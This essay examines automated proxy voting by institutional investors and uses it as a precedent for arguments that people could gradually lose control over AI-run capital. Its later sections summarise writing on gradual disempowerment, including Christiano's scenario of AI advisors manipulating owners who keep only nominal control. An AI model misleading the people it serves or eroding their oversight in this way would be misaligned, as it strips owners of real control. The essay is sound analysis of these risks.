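# Automated shareholder voting as a precedent for handing ownership decisions to AI

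## How institutional shareholders vote and why they automate it

Automated shareholder voting lets a software platform cast an investor's votes at company meetings, following rules set in advance. Pension funds, mutual funds and other large investors hold shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, most of which hold a meeting every year. Many of these investors hire a proxy advisor, a firm that researches the ballots, recommends how to vote and often casts the votes as well. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Voting is one of the few formal ways owners exercise ownership judgment, which means deciding how a company should be run and by whom. Owners who automate their votes have already handed part of that judgment to a routine, and their experience may offer some evidence of what would happen if they handed far more of it to AI.

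### What shareholders decide, and who votes

The standard item on an annual ballot is the election of directors, the board members who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders also approve plans that pay staff in shares and changes to the company's share capital, according to SIFMA's *Asset Management Fundamentals* (2025), a primer from the trade association of American brokers, banks and asset managers. They vote on mergers too, and since 2011 most US public companies have had to hold "say on pay" votes on executive pay. These votes are advisory, so the board may ignore the result. Shareholders can also put proposals on the ballot, on anything from board rules to climate policy, and many of these are advisory as well.

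Even in a director election, shareholders' votes can have little effect. *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that under the plurality rule, a director who runs unopposed needs only one vote to win. Shareholders can "withhold" their votes in protest, which may influence the board's later choices but does not unseat anyone. Under the majority rule, a director needs the votes of a majority of the shares voted or present, so votes against can affect the result.

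*Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) estimates that around 95% of ballot items provoke little dispute. But a ballot has many items, and one disputed item is enough to make a meeting contentious. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) found that Glass Lewis's standard advice went against management on at least one item at nearly 45% of meetings in a US sample from 2011 to 2017. A voting routine therefore has to handle many formalities and a small number of real disagreements spread across many meetings.

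Few shareholders attend the meeting. Most vote by proxy, which is a written authorisation for someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes as instructed. Whoever owns the shares on a "record date" that the company announces beforehand has the right to vote. Most American investors hold their shares through a bank or broker, so they send in a voting instruction form and the bank or broker passes the vote on, as the SEC's investor page *Shareholder Voting* describes.

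A saver who invests through a fund is even further removed from the vote. The saver owns shares of the fund, the fund owns shares of the company, and the fund's manager votes them. A pension plan with its own separate account can keep the vote or leave it to the manager, but an ordinary fund investor has no vote at the company. Some managers have begun to offer pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors choose how to vote their portion of the fund's shares, though SIFMA described these programmes in 2025 as still in their infancy. Most savers therefore delegate voting to a person or a firm before any software is involved. This delegation also greatly concentrates votes. Lux and colleagues report that three giant managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at annual meetings of S&P 500 companies.

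### Proxy advisors and three kinds of policy

The second delegation is from the manager to a proxy advisor. ISS opened in 1985 and at first served public pension funds and other investors interested in how boards work. Glass Lewis followed in 2003. Together they have more than 90% of the US market, with over 3,000 clients for ISS and about 1,300 for Glass Lewis. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns ISS, and a Canadian private equity firm, Peloton Capital Management, owns Glass Lewis. The advisors own no voting stock in the companies they judge. They benefit from scale because an analyst reads a company's filing once and the firm sells the analysis to every client that holds the shares.

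An advisor makes a recommendation by applying a policy, which is a written set of voting rules, to the facts of a company. A benchmark policy is the advisor's own standard set, the same for every client. For a custom policy, the client chooses the rules itself. A ready-made policy is a themed set that the client picks from a menu. The Glass Lewis clients in the study by Hu and colleagues used five ready-made policies: Catholic, ESG (environmental, social and governance), Public Pension, Taft-Hartley (for union pension plans) and MacBride (named after a fair-employment code for Northern Ireland).

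Outsiders long knew little about which of these policies investors used, because researchers could normally see only the votes. Hu and colleagues obtained anonymised records from Glass Lewis covering 333 institutions and about 25,000 funds. Some 78% of the funds had a custom policy, 1.4% used a ready-made one, and 20% received only the benchmark recommendations. The share with a custom policy was lower among institutions, at about 55%, because the fund families that customise tend to be big. ISS similarly reports that about 86% of the shares it voted in 2022 followed a client's custom policy.

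A "custom" policy can range from a few tweaks to the benchmark to a separate rulebook with many conditions. Low customisation was the most common among Glass Lewis's institutional clients, at 28.5% of all institutions, but medium and high customisation covered more than three quarters of assets. The records give each fund's policy type as of 2022, not for the years in which it voted. This would be a serious weakness if clients switched often, but they don't seem to, since only one institution changed its choice between 2020 and 2022.

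The market is moving further toward customized recommendations. ISS ran about 480 custom policies in 2025, and Glass Lewis has announced that it will replace its single benchmark recommendation with separate recommendations for each client from the 2027 season.

### One ballot, from filing to count

Take a fund with a custom policy, and a company in its portfolio that will hold its annual meeting on a Friday in May.

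Some weeks before the shareholder meeting, the company files its proxy statement, which lists each item and how management wants shareholders to vote. Analysts at the proxy advisor read it and write a report with a benchmark recommendation on every item. Suppose one director sits on many other boards. The benchmark policy treats such "busy" directors as poor monitors, so the advisor recommends voting against this one. The fund, however, places a high priority on environmental oversight, and its policy makes an exception for a busy director whose board does that job well. Hu and colleagues use much the same case to show how two sensible policies can lead to different votes on the same director.

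When the fund first set up its policy, the advisor's staff turned it into code. Glass Lewis's page *Custom Policies to Advance Your Stewardship Goals* describes analysts who "codify your policy in our rules-based application". The software now applies the fund's rules to the data that the analysts have collected and returns a vote for the director, so nobody needs to reread the filing. Custom recommendations are generally ready within four hours of the standard report, according to another Glass Lewis page, *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting*.

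The voting platform then fills in the fund's ballot to match, a step the SEC's 2020 guidance calls "pre-population." The ballot now has a vote entered for every item, though no one at the fund has looked at any of them.

A fund's staff can open the ballot, read both the custom and the benchmark recommendation, do some research and change any of the votes. The fund can also set alerts for the kinds of item it wants to review itself. If nobody does anything, the platform submits the pre-filled ballot on a date the fund chose in advance, which is called auto-submission. Most funds in the Glass Lewis data had set this at four days before the meeting, so the ballot for a Friday meeting goes in on Monday. For Monday meetings, the usual lead is six days because of the weekend. Most of the other funds either had the platform submit as soon as the recommendation arrived or left auto-submission off.

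The fund can still reopen a submitted ballot and change its vote until voting closes, which in this example is Thursday. Glass Lewis (2020), defending its platform against talk of "robo-voting", called the ability to override a pre-filled vote the platform's most important feature. A company that dislikes Glass Lewis's advice has up to a week to send a response, which Glass Lewis passes on to clients with a reissued report. The company may also file new material with the SEC. A fund whose platform submits on receipt will have voted before any of this arrives, so its vote will change only if someone notices the new material and reopens the ballot.

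After the deadline, the company counts the last completed proxy it received for each holding. A vote submitted automatically, without anyone opening the ballot, counts as much as one an analyst spent a week researching. Most items other than director elections pass with a majority of the shares voted or present.

### What a vote is worth

Why would a professional investor leave so much to a default? Some arithmetic helps. Imagine a fund that owns 0.1% of a company worth $10 billion, a stake of $10 million. An item is on the ballot, and the better outcome would add 0.1% to the company's value, or $10 million. The fund's part of that gain is $10,000. But the fund's vote earns it only if the vote is pivotal, meaning large enough to change the result. Give that a chance of 1%:

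$10 billion × 0.1% × 0.1% × 1% = $100

So voting the right way is worth $100 to the fund's investors, but a manager who charges 0.1% of assets a year collects only an extra 10 cents a year.

The 1% is a high estimate. Matsusaka and Shu's *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* examined more than 65 million votes by US mutual funds from 2008 to 2021. It classed a fund family as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched one source of recommendations (ISS, Glass Lewis or the company's management). About a third of families met that test in 2021, but robo-voters cast only around 2% of the votes in recent years. The winning margin was smaller than their combined share in fewer than 2% of elections. A single holder with 0.1% of the shares would be pivotal far less often than all robo-voters combined.

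In the example, the fund's investors gain $100, while the manager gains only 10 cents a year in fees. Suppose that researching the item properly takes an analyst 20 minutes and costs $20. The investors would come out $80 ahead, but the manager, who pays the analyst, would need 200 years of fees to recover the money. Any research that costs more than a few cents and less than $100 is therefore worthwhile for the investors but loses money for the manager. The incentive to do research is weaker still because 99.9% of the gain from a well-judged vote goes to other shareholders, including rival funds, who did none of the work.

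If the manager instead holds 5% of the company and has a 10% chance of being pivotal, the vote is worth $50,000 to investors and $50 a year to the manager, enough to pay for about an hour of somebody's attention. A 10% chance is not absurd on a contested item, since nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in recent seasons ended within a margin of 10% or less, by a BlackRock count that Lux and colleagues cite. A merger vote would justify spending a good deal more. The example also leaves out reputation, and a manager who loses a large pension client over careless voting loses far more than 10 cents. Even so, the manager still has too little at stake in an ordinary item at an ordinary company to justify studying it.

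The number of votes is another reason to automate. Vanguard's funds voted on 168,786 proposals at 19,357 meetings in the year to June 2018, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary of Vanguard's stewardship report. By 2025 the figure was 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies (Morrison, 2026, *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). At ten minutes per proposal, the 2018 votes would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 people working full time. At two hours per proposal, they would take about 170 people, and the American part of the work falls mostly between March and June. Vanguard could afford either, but Lux and colleagues argue that most managers found it too expensive to do their own research on thousands of companies, and that proxy advisors filled this gap.

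A policy changes this calculation because the manager only has to decide each issue once. A $5 billion fund with 500 holdings like the one above and ten items on each ballot faces 5,000 votes a year, worth $500 in fees altogether. No one can research 5,000 items for $500, but someone can spend a day deciding how the fund should vote on busy directors and let software apply that decision to every ballot. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues find that funds that customise hold more companies on average than funds that don't (51 against 40), and that the more companies an institution holds, the more likely its funds are to customise.

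Still, $500 is probably less than a proxy advisor charges for the service, so a manager in this position who considered only fee income might do better not to vote.

### How the law added to demand

American regulators made it look risky for institutions to throw away their votes. In February 1988 the Department of Labor, which oversees private pension plans, wrote to the head of the retirement board at the cosmetics company Avon. Hostile takeovers were common at the time, and a pension fund's vote could decide who controlled a company. *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020) describes the letter as a response to a series of letters from chief executives. According to the department's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994), the Avon Letter established that managing a plan's shares includes voting them, so managers owe the plan's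 members the same care in voting as in buying and selling. A manager could not escape that responsibility merely by following someone else's directions, and had to keep accurate records of the votes.

The SEC extended the idea to investment managers generally in 2003. (Their legal name is "investment advisers", but they are different from proxy advisors.) Under its rule, *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003), a manager with authority over clients' votes must have written voting policies designed to serve the clients' best interests, and must tell clients how to find out how it voted. The SEC added that the duty of care requires such a manager to vote, unless voting would cost the client more than it was likely to bring in.

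The SEC's treatment of conflicts of interest did more to encourage automation, because it let managers defend a vote by showing that they had used little of their own judgment. A manager that runs a company's pension plan, for example, has a reason to keep that company's executives happy. The SEC said a manager could show that a conflict had not influenced its vote by following a pre-determined policy that either left it little discretion or required it to follow the recommendations of an independent third party.

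In 2004 the SEC's staff built on this in two letters, one to ISS and one to a smaller proxy advisor, Egan-Jones. In *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004), the staff wrote that an independent firm's recommendations "may cleanse the vote of the adviser's conflict". They also told managers to check first that the firm was competent and impartial, a condition many accounts omit. The SEC has since withdrawn both letters. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, conceded that past SEC actions may have led managers to see proxy advisors as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor". He also conceded that the practice of relying on them spread from conflicted votes to ordinary ones.

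Daly, a critic of the proxy advisors, emphasizes this history. The law can't be the full explanation, since ISS opened three years before the Avon Letter, but it does explain why managers vote when a vote earns them so little. Managers who earn 10 cents from a vote will mostly not bother unless they believe they must cast every ballot and have a record to show for it. If they believe that, they will buy the cheapest respectable way of filling in the ballot. Daly described managers of computer-driven funds who voted an advisor's defaults because it felt "safer" than not voting. The SEC did not spell out that managers of index funds and similar funds may agree with their clients not to vote at all until it issued the guidance that Almazora (2026) reported on 2 December in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*.

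## The argument from automated voting to AI-run capital

A large investor can cast thousands of votes a year without anyone on its staff opening a ballot. It still owns the shares and can change any vote, but it may have little real control left. Some AI researchers fear the same for people in general. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed this thesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover.

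### Explicit and implicit control

Economies, states and cultures serve people's wishes tolerably well today, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute to two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. Implicit control exists because institutions need human labour and cooperation. For example, a government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive, and police officers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. This kind of control works without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than explicit control, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

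The argument's main real-world example is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on its citizens' taxes and can give less attention to what they want. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and ran its police with machines would need its citizens even less.

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument about the economy from two American figures. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to supply it. If AI did most of the work, most wages would disappear and most people would spend less. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. A company that insisted on close human supervision would decide more slowly than its rivals and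 depend on experts who take years to train, while its rivals could copy a trained system for the price of the computing. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so there may be few people left who could take the work back.

Even a healthy state may not be able to repair a failing economy. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can live on it, but the government no longer needs their taxes and controls their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost their influence over the economy now depend on a state they are also losing influence over. Rich AI companies could meanwhile lobby for looser rules and pay to shape public opinion. These losses of influence reinforce each other until people can no longer "meaningfully command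 resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system set out to seize power.

### What would happen to owners

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's part in economic decisions to shrink as labour's share of GDP falls toward zero, even though people might live well on income from capital. They call this relative disempowerment. They doubt that close supervision would prevent it, since AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Their view counts against the obvious objection that people will still give the orders because they will own the AI systems and the companies that use them.

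They also raise the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves, citing Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on how automated investing, corporate governance and labour could together produce "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". Their proposed remedies include limits on what AI systems may own, and they want someone to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. The paper does not mention shareholder votes or proxy advisors.

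Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay they cite, discusses ownership more fully. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Millidge explains that much of the growth came from factories and railways the landowners did not own, and that it was hard to spread money across companies that did not exist yet. Newcomers also kept part of every gain. If incumbents lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, their share falls by more than half after 69 rounds, and Millidge thinks the actual loss per round is far larger.

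After giving reasons why owners might end up owning less, Millidge argues that they have little control even over what they still own. Someone who owns shares in every company in an index has little incentive to study any one of them, and each company's managers know far more about the business. Ownership therefore protects mainly against the worst abuses. Millidge expects this knowledge gap to widen when AIs run companies, until people have "nominal ownership" and little practical power, perhaps long before their share of the wealth falls.

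### The argument in six steps

Automated voting is relevant to this last reason, because it shows what diversified owners do with a right they can hand to a routine. Nobody appears to have published the full argument from that experience to AI. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Owners delegate a decision when judging it well costs them more than it returns.
2. Their control then becomes nominal: they can still decide or override on paper, but they seldom affect what happens.
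3. Because many owners use the same few routines, their decisions become correlated.
4. Influence moves to the policy author, meaning whoever writes the rule, model or instructions that decide a vote when no one intervenes.
5. AI systems share the features that cause all this, and owners will give them more of the owner's role.
6. The result is hard to reverse.

Conclusion: the owners of AI-run capital may keep their legal title to it and lose control of it.

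The conclusion depends only on steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. Steps 3 and 4, on correlation and the power of policy authors, determine how much damage a mistake does and who gains the influence that owners lose. Without them, owners who each used a different routine could still lose control one by one, though their mistakes would partly cancel out. Someone who gave each of the four necessary steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together about a 66% chance. At 80% each, the combined chance is about 41%.

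Several authors have made parts of the argument. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, predicted that investors would "own" shares of increasingly profitable companies while advisors manipulated them into thinking their money was affecting the world. This is a form of nominal control, but Christiano presents it as a forecast and cites no voting record. Millidge covers the weak incentives of diversified owners and comes closest to the conclusion, but uses the aristocracy as evidence and does not discuss proxy advisors.

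In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026), a company director, starts from proxy advisors, arguing that they began as a way to coordinate shareholders' judgment and became a substitute for it. Sadowsky says AI "relocates" judgment into model design, training data and the rules for overriding the system. Together, these claims make up much of steps 2, 4 and 5. But Sadowsky's worry is that an AI system will misread a company's disclosures, and the commentary does not discuss people losing control of the economy.

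In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues cite Matsusaka and Shu on robo-voting and Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, but they argue that AI representatives could give small investors more influence than they have now. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AI and owned by humans. It considers the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment, but does not look at how shareholders have used their votes.

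### What would support or defeat each step

The case that owners delegate because judgment costs more than it earns is already fairly strong. In the earlier example, a fund manager gained 10 cents a year from a vote that cost $20 to research. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, explain how index fund managers behave through agency costs, the losses that arise when people act for others whose interests differ from their own. The three largest index managers have hired more staff for this work since 2019, but according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the hiring has not kept pace with the number of meetings and proposals.

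If owners delegate because of cost, they should delegate less as their stakes grow and when the result is in doubt. Evidence that holders of 5% of a company followed a default on a close merger vote as readily as holders of 0.1% would count against step 1. Legal pressure is a rival explanation. If many index fund managers now use the SEC's recent guidance to agree with their clients not to vote, they probably bought a voting routine largely because of the supposed duty to vote, and low returns explain only why they did so little research.

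Evidence on nominal control is harder to interpret. The obvious measure is how often owners override a pre-filled vote, but a low number can mean that owners are inattentive or that they are satisfied. An owner whose carefully considered custom policy produces the votes it would have chosen anyway has saved time without losing anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI in general: people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. A better test would have owners research a sample of items on which the platform had voted automatically, without seeing those votes, and then compare their choices with the platform's. If the two often differed on contested items and the owners had never noticed, their control was nominal. Frequent overrides on the items that matter most would be evidence against this step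 in the argument.

Some owners also lost their vote for reasons unrelated to automation. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) compares two people who buy the same shares, one through a fund and the other through a brokerage app. The law has in effect required the fund's manager to vote at its own discretion in most circumstances, but largely forbids the broker to do so. The fund investor would have no vote at those companies even if the manager researched every ballot by hand, so that loss can't count as evidence about automated voting.

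To establish the correlation the argument needs, evidence must come from contested ballot items and show that funds with different aims vote the same way because they share a source of advice. Similar votes alone are not enough, because most items are routine and sensible people judging them independently would mostly agree. It would help to compare similar funds that use different advisors and see whether their votes diverge when the advisors disagree. Correlation also matters less if the shared votes rarely decide the outcome, as Matsusaka and Shu found for robo-voters. Their count leaves out funds that follow an advisor most of the time, and the three giant index managers if they vote by their own rules. However, *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a philosophy paper on the power of these managers, argues that they often defer to proxy advisors, which makes the advisors "an important locus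 of coordination".

A change in a standard policy would help show whether influence has moved to the policy's author. If an advisor tightens its rule on directors who sit on many boards, and nothing else about those directors changes, a drop in votes for them suggests the advisor's influence. The evidence is stronger if companies change their boards in advance to satisfy the rule. But advisors consult their clients and want to keep them, so a new rule may only reflect what investors had already come to think. If so, the votes of investors who don't use the advisor should shift at about the same time.

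Custom policies complicate the matter further, because a fund is its own policy author if it really wrote its own rules, but mostly isn't if it only changed two lines of the benchmark. The same issue arises when fund investors choose from a menu of policies. *Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* treats the choice of default as one of the hard design problems, because many of these investors are "rationally apathetic", meaning they have good reason not to spend time on the question.

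Step 5 combines a comparison with a forecast, and the comparison looks reasonable. Like an advisor's research, an AI model is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so a few suppliers could end up serving most owners. A busy owner will also find a model's reasoning at least as hard to check as an advisor's report.

But cheaper research could also let funds vote on better information than they do now. An AI system that researched a ballot item properly for five cents would be worth buying even for the manager who earns 10 cents from the vote. The manager would regain some control only if someone there read the research rather than simply letting the system vote.

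The voting record can't show whether owners will hand over more than votes, such as the choice of executives or investments. Evidence on that has to come from what companies and investors do with AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will set the goals, machines will do the work, and a shrinking number of people will vouch for the results. It predicts that without better ways to verify the machines' work, the result will be a "Hollow Economy" with a great deal of measured activity and little human control. This prediction comes from an economic model, and it would look less likely if companies that use AI heavily kept as many people checking decisions as before and gave them the time and authority to stop a decision.

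The last step, that delegation is hard to reverse, needs evidence from owners who have tried to reverse it. It would support the argument if they found that they no longer had anyone who knew how to judge a ballot, or that rivals who kept delegating undercut them on fees. Owners who brought the work back in-house within a year or two, at a bearable cost, would weaken it. Few owners switch in the Glass Lewis data, but that isn't enough evidence because the rest could have been either stuck or content.

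### When a precedent is good evidence

In both automated voting and AI-run capital, software acts for an owner who isn't watching. That similarity proves very little about whether owners will lose control, since a thermostat also runs unwatched and its owner keeps control of the house.

A precedent is good evidence when the cause of the old outcome is also present in the new case and nothing there cancels it. Rentier states are a relevant precedent for Kulveit and colleagues, even though they have nothing to do with software, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has the same weak incentive to serve them whether its money comes from oil or from AI. Millidge treats the aristocracy in the same way, listing the causes of its decline and considering whether each would recur.

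The same voting record can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on why owners delegated. If they delegated because each decision was worth too little to study, that reason also applies to AI-run companies, which would make more decisions, faster, about things their owners understand less well. But if owners delegated because regulators made it the safe choice, the reason applies only where the law treats reliance on an AI system as a defence. Comparing countries with and without a duty to vote, or large and small holders under the same law, would help distinguish the two explanations.

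Even if both cases share a cause, something in the new case might offset it, most obviously cheap research. There is also a risk of choosing a precedent because it supports the fear. Owners delegate many things, including the daily running of their companies, and often benefit. A fair test requires counting those cases and explaining why AI-run capital should resemble the ones that went badly.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

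The weakest conclusion one could draw from automated voting is that delegation can go wrong, and a single good case would establish it. For example, a fund whose platform votes as soon as a recommendation arrives may miss a later correction and cast a vote it would not have chosen. Few people would deny that this can happen, or that an AI system could do something similar, and the risk is reason enough to set alerts and check samples.

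Showing that delegation tends to go wrong requires comparing rates. Across many owners and years, delegated votes would have to depart from what the owners wanted more often, or with worse consequences, than the votes they would realistically have cast otherwise. That comparison has to account for owners who would not have voted at all and for the mistakes tired analysts make in May, when many shareholder meetings are held. Researchers have tens of millions of votes to work with, so the precedent could be most informative on this question. The finding would extend to AI only if the same cause were at work in both cases.

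The claim that delegation to AI will end in a lasting loss of human control goes much further. Even Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about what "could" happen, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that, unless the AI systems are misaligned, they give little reason to expect everyone to lose power, including the people who run the leading states and AI companies. For the claim to hold, delegation would have to spread from votes to most of what owners do, and attempts to take decisions back would have to fail in law and politics as well as in business.

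The implicit controls would also have to weaken, and automated voting has hardly affected them, since a company whose shareholders all vote by default still needs people to work for it and buy what it sells. If investors turned out to take decisions back easily whenever the stakes rose, that would be real evidence against the claim. Finding that they couldn't would make the claim only somewhat more likely, because an owner's vote is a small part of the control that people would have to lose.

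## Real and nominal control over a delegated vote

### Delegation, automation and abdication

An investor that lets a platform vote its shares may still control them. Critics of robo-voting often confuse delegation, automation and abdication, but only abdication makes control nominal. An owner delegates a vote when someone else decides it within limits that the owner sets and can change. An owner automates a vote when a rule or program produces it without anyone having to act on that ballot. An owner abdicates when it keeps the right to decide but neither sets the terms nor looks at the results.

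Delegation and automation can occur separately. A manager can delegate without automating by paying an analyst to study each merger and cast the vote, or can keep the decisions in-house and automate them by running its own voting rules through a spreadsheet. Voting by hand doesn't guarantee control, since an employee who opens every ballot and clicks "submit" without reading it has no real control over the vote.

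To detect abdication, it helps to ask whether the owner's votes would change if its views changed, and whether the owner would find out if the votes departed from its views.

Three hypothetical funds each vote on 1,000 items a year and use the same proxy advisor, which opposes management on 40 of them. The benchmark fund accepted the advisor's standard policy without reading it. The rule-writing fund spent a month on a detailed custom policy, which produces a different vote from the standard policy on 100 items. Staff at these two funds open no ballots. Staff at the reading fund study every item and side with management each time, so their votes match the advisor's on the 960 items where it also backs management.

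The rule-writing fund has real control over whatever its policy covers. If its managers came to care more about executive pay, they could change hundreds of votes by editing a rule. But managers who never sample their votes would not know if an analyst at the advisor had coded a rule wrongly, or if a rule that suits ordinary companies gave an absurd answer at a bankrupt one.

The benchmark fund fails on both counts, because its votes change when the advisor's opinions change and nobody at the fund would notice. The reading fund agrees with the advisor only because both agree with management, so it would vote as before if the advisor reversed its policy. A manager who had read the benchmark policy, compared it with the fund's own views and decided it was good enough would have delegated sensibly, even though the voting record would be the same as the benchmark fund's.

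### What match rates measure

Most counts of robo-voting use match rates, meaning how often an investor's votes agree with a given set of recommendations. Two common cut-offs would classify the three funds like this:

| Fund | Votes matching the benchmark | Over 95% with the advisor? | At least 99% with the advisor or management? | Ballots opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writing | 90% | No | No | None |
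| Benchmark | 100% | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reading | 96% | Yes | Yes, with management | All |

The fund that read everything counts as a robo-voter under both tests, while the rule-writing fund, which opened nothing, passes as independent.

Matsusaka and Shu use the 99% cut-off in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*. They inferred which advisor each fund used from the formatting of its Form N-PX, the filing in which funds report their votes, because American funds seldom disclose this. In 2021, 22% of fund families matched ISS's recommendations on at least 99% of their votes, 4% matched Glass Lewis's and 6% matched management's, about a third in total. With a 99.9% cut-off, the total falls to 20%. Robo-voting by the 99% measure grew between 2009 and 2013 and has been roughly stable since.

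The third of families that follow ISS or management are mostly small, so they cast only about 2% of the votes and could have decided fewer than 2% of elections. Even these figures may overstate their power as a bloc, because the two groups vote on opposite sides whenever ISS opposes management.

The count also understates robo-voting in other ways. Matsusaka and Shu leave out pension funds, where they suspect robo-voting is substantial. They also miss funds that study a few issues and let the advisor decide everything else. A fund that researches 3% of its ballot items, disagrees with the advisor on most of those and never looks at the other 97% would fall below the cut-off. The few elections that robo-voters could have decided were close, and close elections may matter most for how companies are run.

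Two advocacy groups have published counts that sound more alarming. *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), from the American Council for Capital Formation, listed 175 asset managers that voted with ISS more than 95% of the time and together managed over $5 trillion. Matsusaka and Shu describe the council as a "corporate-funded think tank", and companies have an interest in weakening advisors that tell shareholders to vote against their boards. *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank also critical of the advisors, counted 114 investors that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020 and also managed more than $5 trillion.

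These sponsors are a reason to check the council's definitions, though not to ignore its numbers. The council's count includes pension funds, an advantage over Matsusaka and Shu's data. But its 95% cut-off is low enough to include the reading fund. When the council raised the cut-off to 99%, the list shrank from 175 managers to 82, and their assets from over $5 trillion to $1.3 trillion. So managers who departed from ISS on between 1% and 5% of votes held about three quarters of the assets, and those votes could be the ones they had studied.

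The trillions in assets under management are also consistent with Matsusaka and Shu's 2%. Those assets can include bonds, foreign shares and anything else a manager runs, while the 2% is a share only of the votes that mutual funds cast at American companies.

The Manhattan Institute also reported that the number of lockstep investors fell by 5.79% from 2019, which implies 121 that year. Since 33 of the 114 were new, about 40 of the 121 had dropped off the list within a year. Some may have started making their own decisions, while others may have been close to the cut-off and crossed it without changing how they decided their votes. Three quarters of the 33 newcomers had openly moved to a strategy based on an advisor's recommendations, so at least those investors had deliberately chosen to delegate.

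### What Glass Lewis's records add

Hu and colleagues used Glass Lewis records from more than 31,000 American meetings between 2011 and 2017 to infer whether someone at the fund had submitted each ballot, which can't be inferred from match rates. They class a ballot as auto-submitted if it went in on the date the fund had set for automatic submission, or on the usual date, four days before the meeting. They count ballots cast on any other day as submitted by hand. By this measure, funds submitted 36% of their ballots by hand.

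One test of whether voting by hand indicates attention is to look at funds that receive only the benchmark recommendations. When these funds let the platform vote, 95.4% of their ballots matched the benchmark on every item, compared with 74.5% when they voted by hand. The gap was still 17 to 19 percentage points between ballots of the same fund, so it doesn't just reflect some funds being more independent than others. Even so, most ballots submitted by hand were the same as the default.

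The large majority of funds have custom policies, and their auto-submitted ballots matched the benchmark only 74.5% of the time, and only 58.6% of the time when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal. Researchers have often taken a vote against the benchmark as a sign that a fund did its own research. These figures suggest that many such votes come from a rule someone wrote earlier, without anyone looking at the company. On this evidence, funds that write such rules are common, and the match-rate studies largely miss them.

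### The case that automation frees attention

Hu and colleagues argue that this is a good use of a fund's limited time, and they support the argument with a small model. A fund's gain from voting for a proposal is proportional to

X + βY

where X is the part of the proposal's value that is the same for every shareholder, Y is the part that matters only to a fund with a particular outlook, and β is how strongly the fund holds that outlook. In the case of the director who sits on too many boards, X might be −1 because the director is a poor monitor, and Y might be +2 because the board oversees environmental risks well. A fund with a β of 0.2 gets −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and should vote against. A fund with a β of 0.8 gets −1 + 1.6 = +0.6 and should vote for.

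The fund doesn't know X or Y. A benchmark recommendation gives it a rough estimate of X. If it pays for a custom policy, it also gets a rough estimate of X + Y. It can then follow the recommendation or pay for its own research, which gives better estimates of both X and Y.

A custom policy reduces the need for research on most items because the recommendation already takes Y into account. Hu and colleagues call this substitution. But on some contested items, a custom policy can lead the fund to do more research. The fund sees both the benchmark recommendation and its own, and if they disagree, X and βY probably point in opposite directions. In the example, the fund with a β of 0.8 would see "against" from the benchmark and "for" from its own policy, so it would know that the decision is close and that better information could change it. Alerts serve the same purpose, and funds can spend the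 hours they save on routine items on the difficult ones.

The voting records fit this account fairly well. The rate of hand submission rises by about six percentage points when Glass Lewis opposes management on some item, by three when ISS does, and by more than 13 at special meetings, which companies call for matters such as mergers. It also jumps at a company's first contested meeting, and there is no sign of a rise before then. Funds with custom policies show larger increases than funds without them, by an extra 5.0 points when Glass Lewis opposes management and an extra 2.2 points when ISS does. Among funds that vote by hand equally often overall, those with custom policies do a larger share of it at contested meetings.

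If Hu and colleagues are right, banning auto-submission, which the SEC considered in 2019, could reduce funds' control over their votes. Staff who had to submit every ballot by hand would have less time for the few that need thought, and some funds might give up their custom policies and go back to the benchmark policy.

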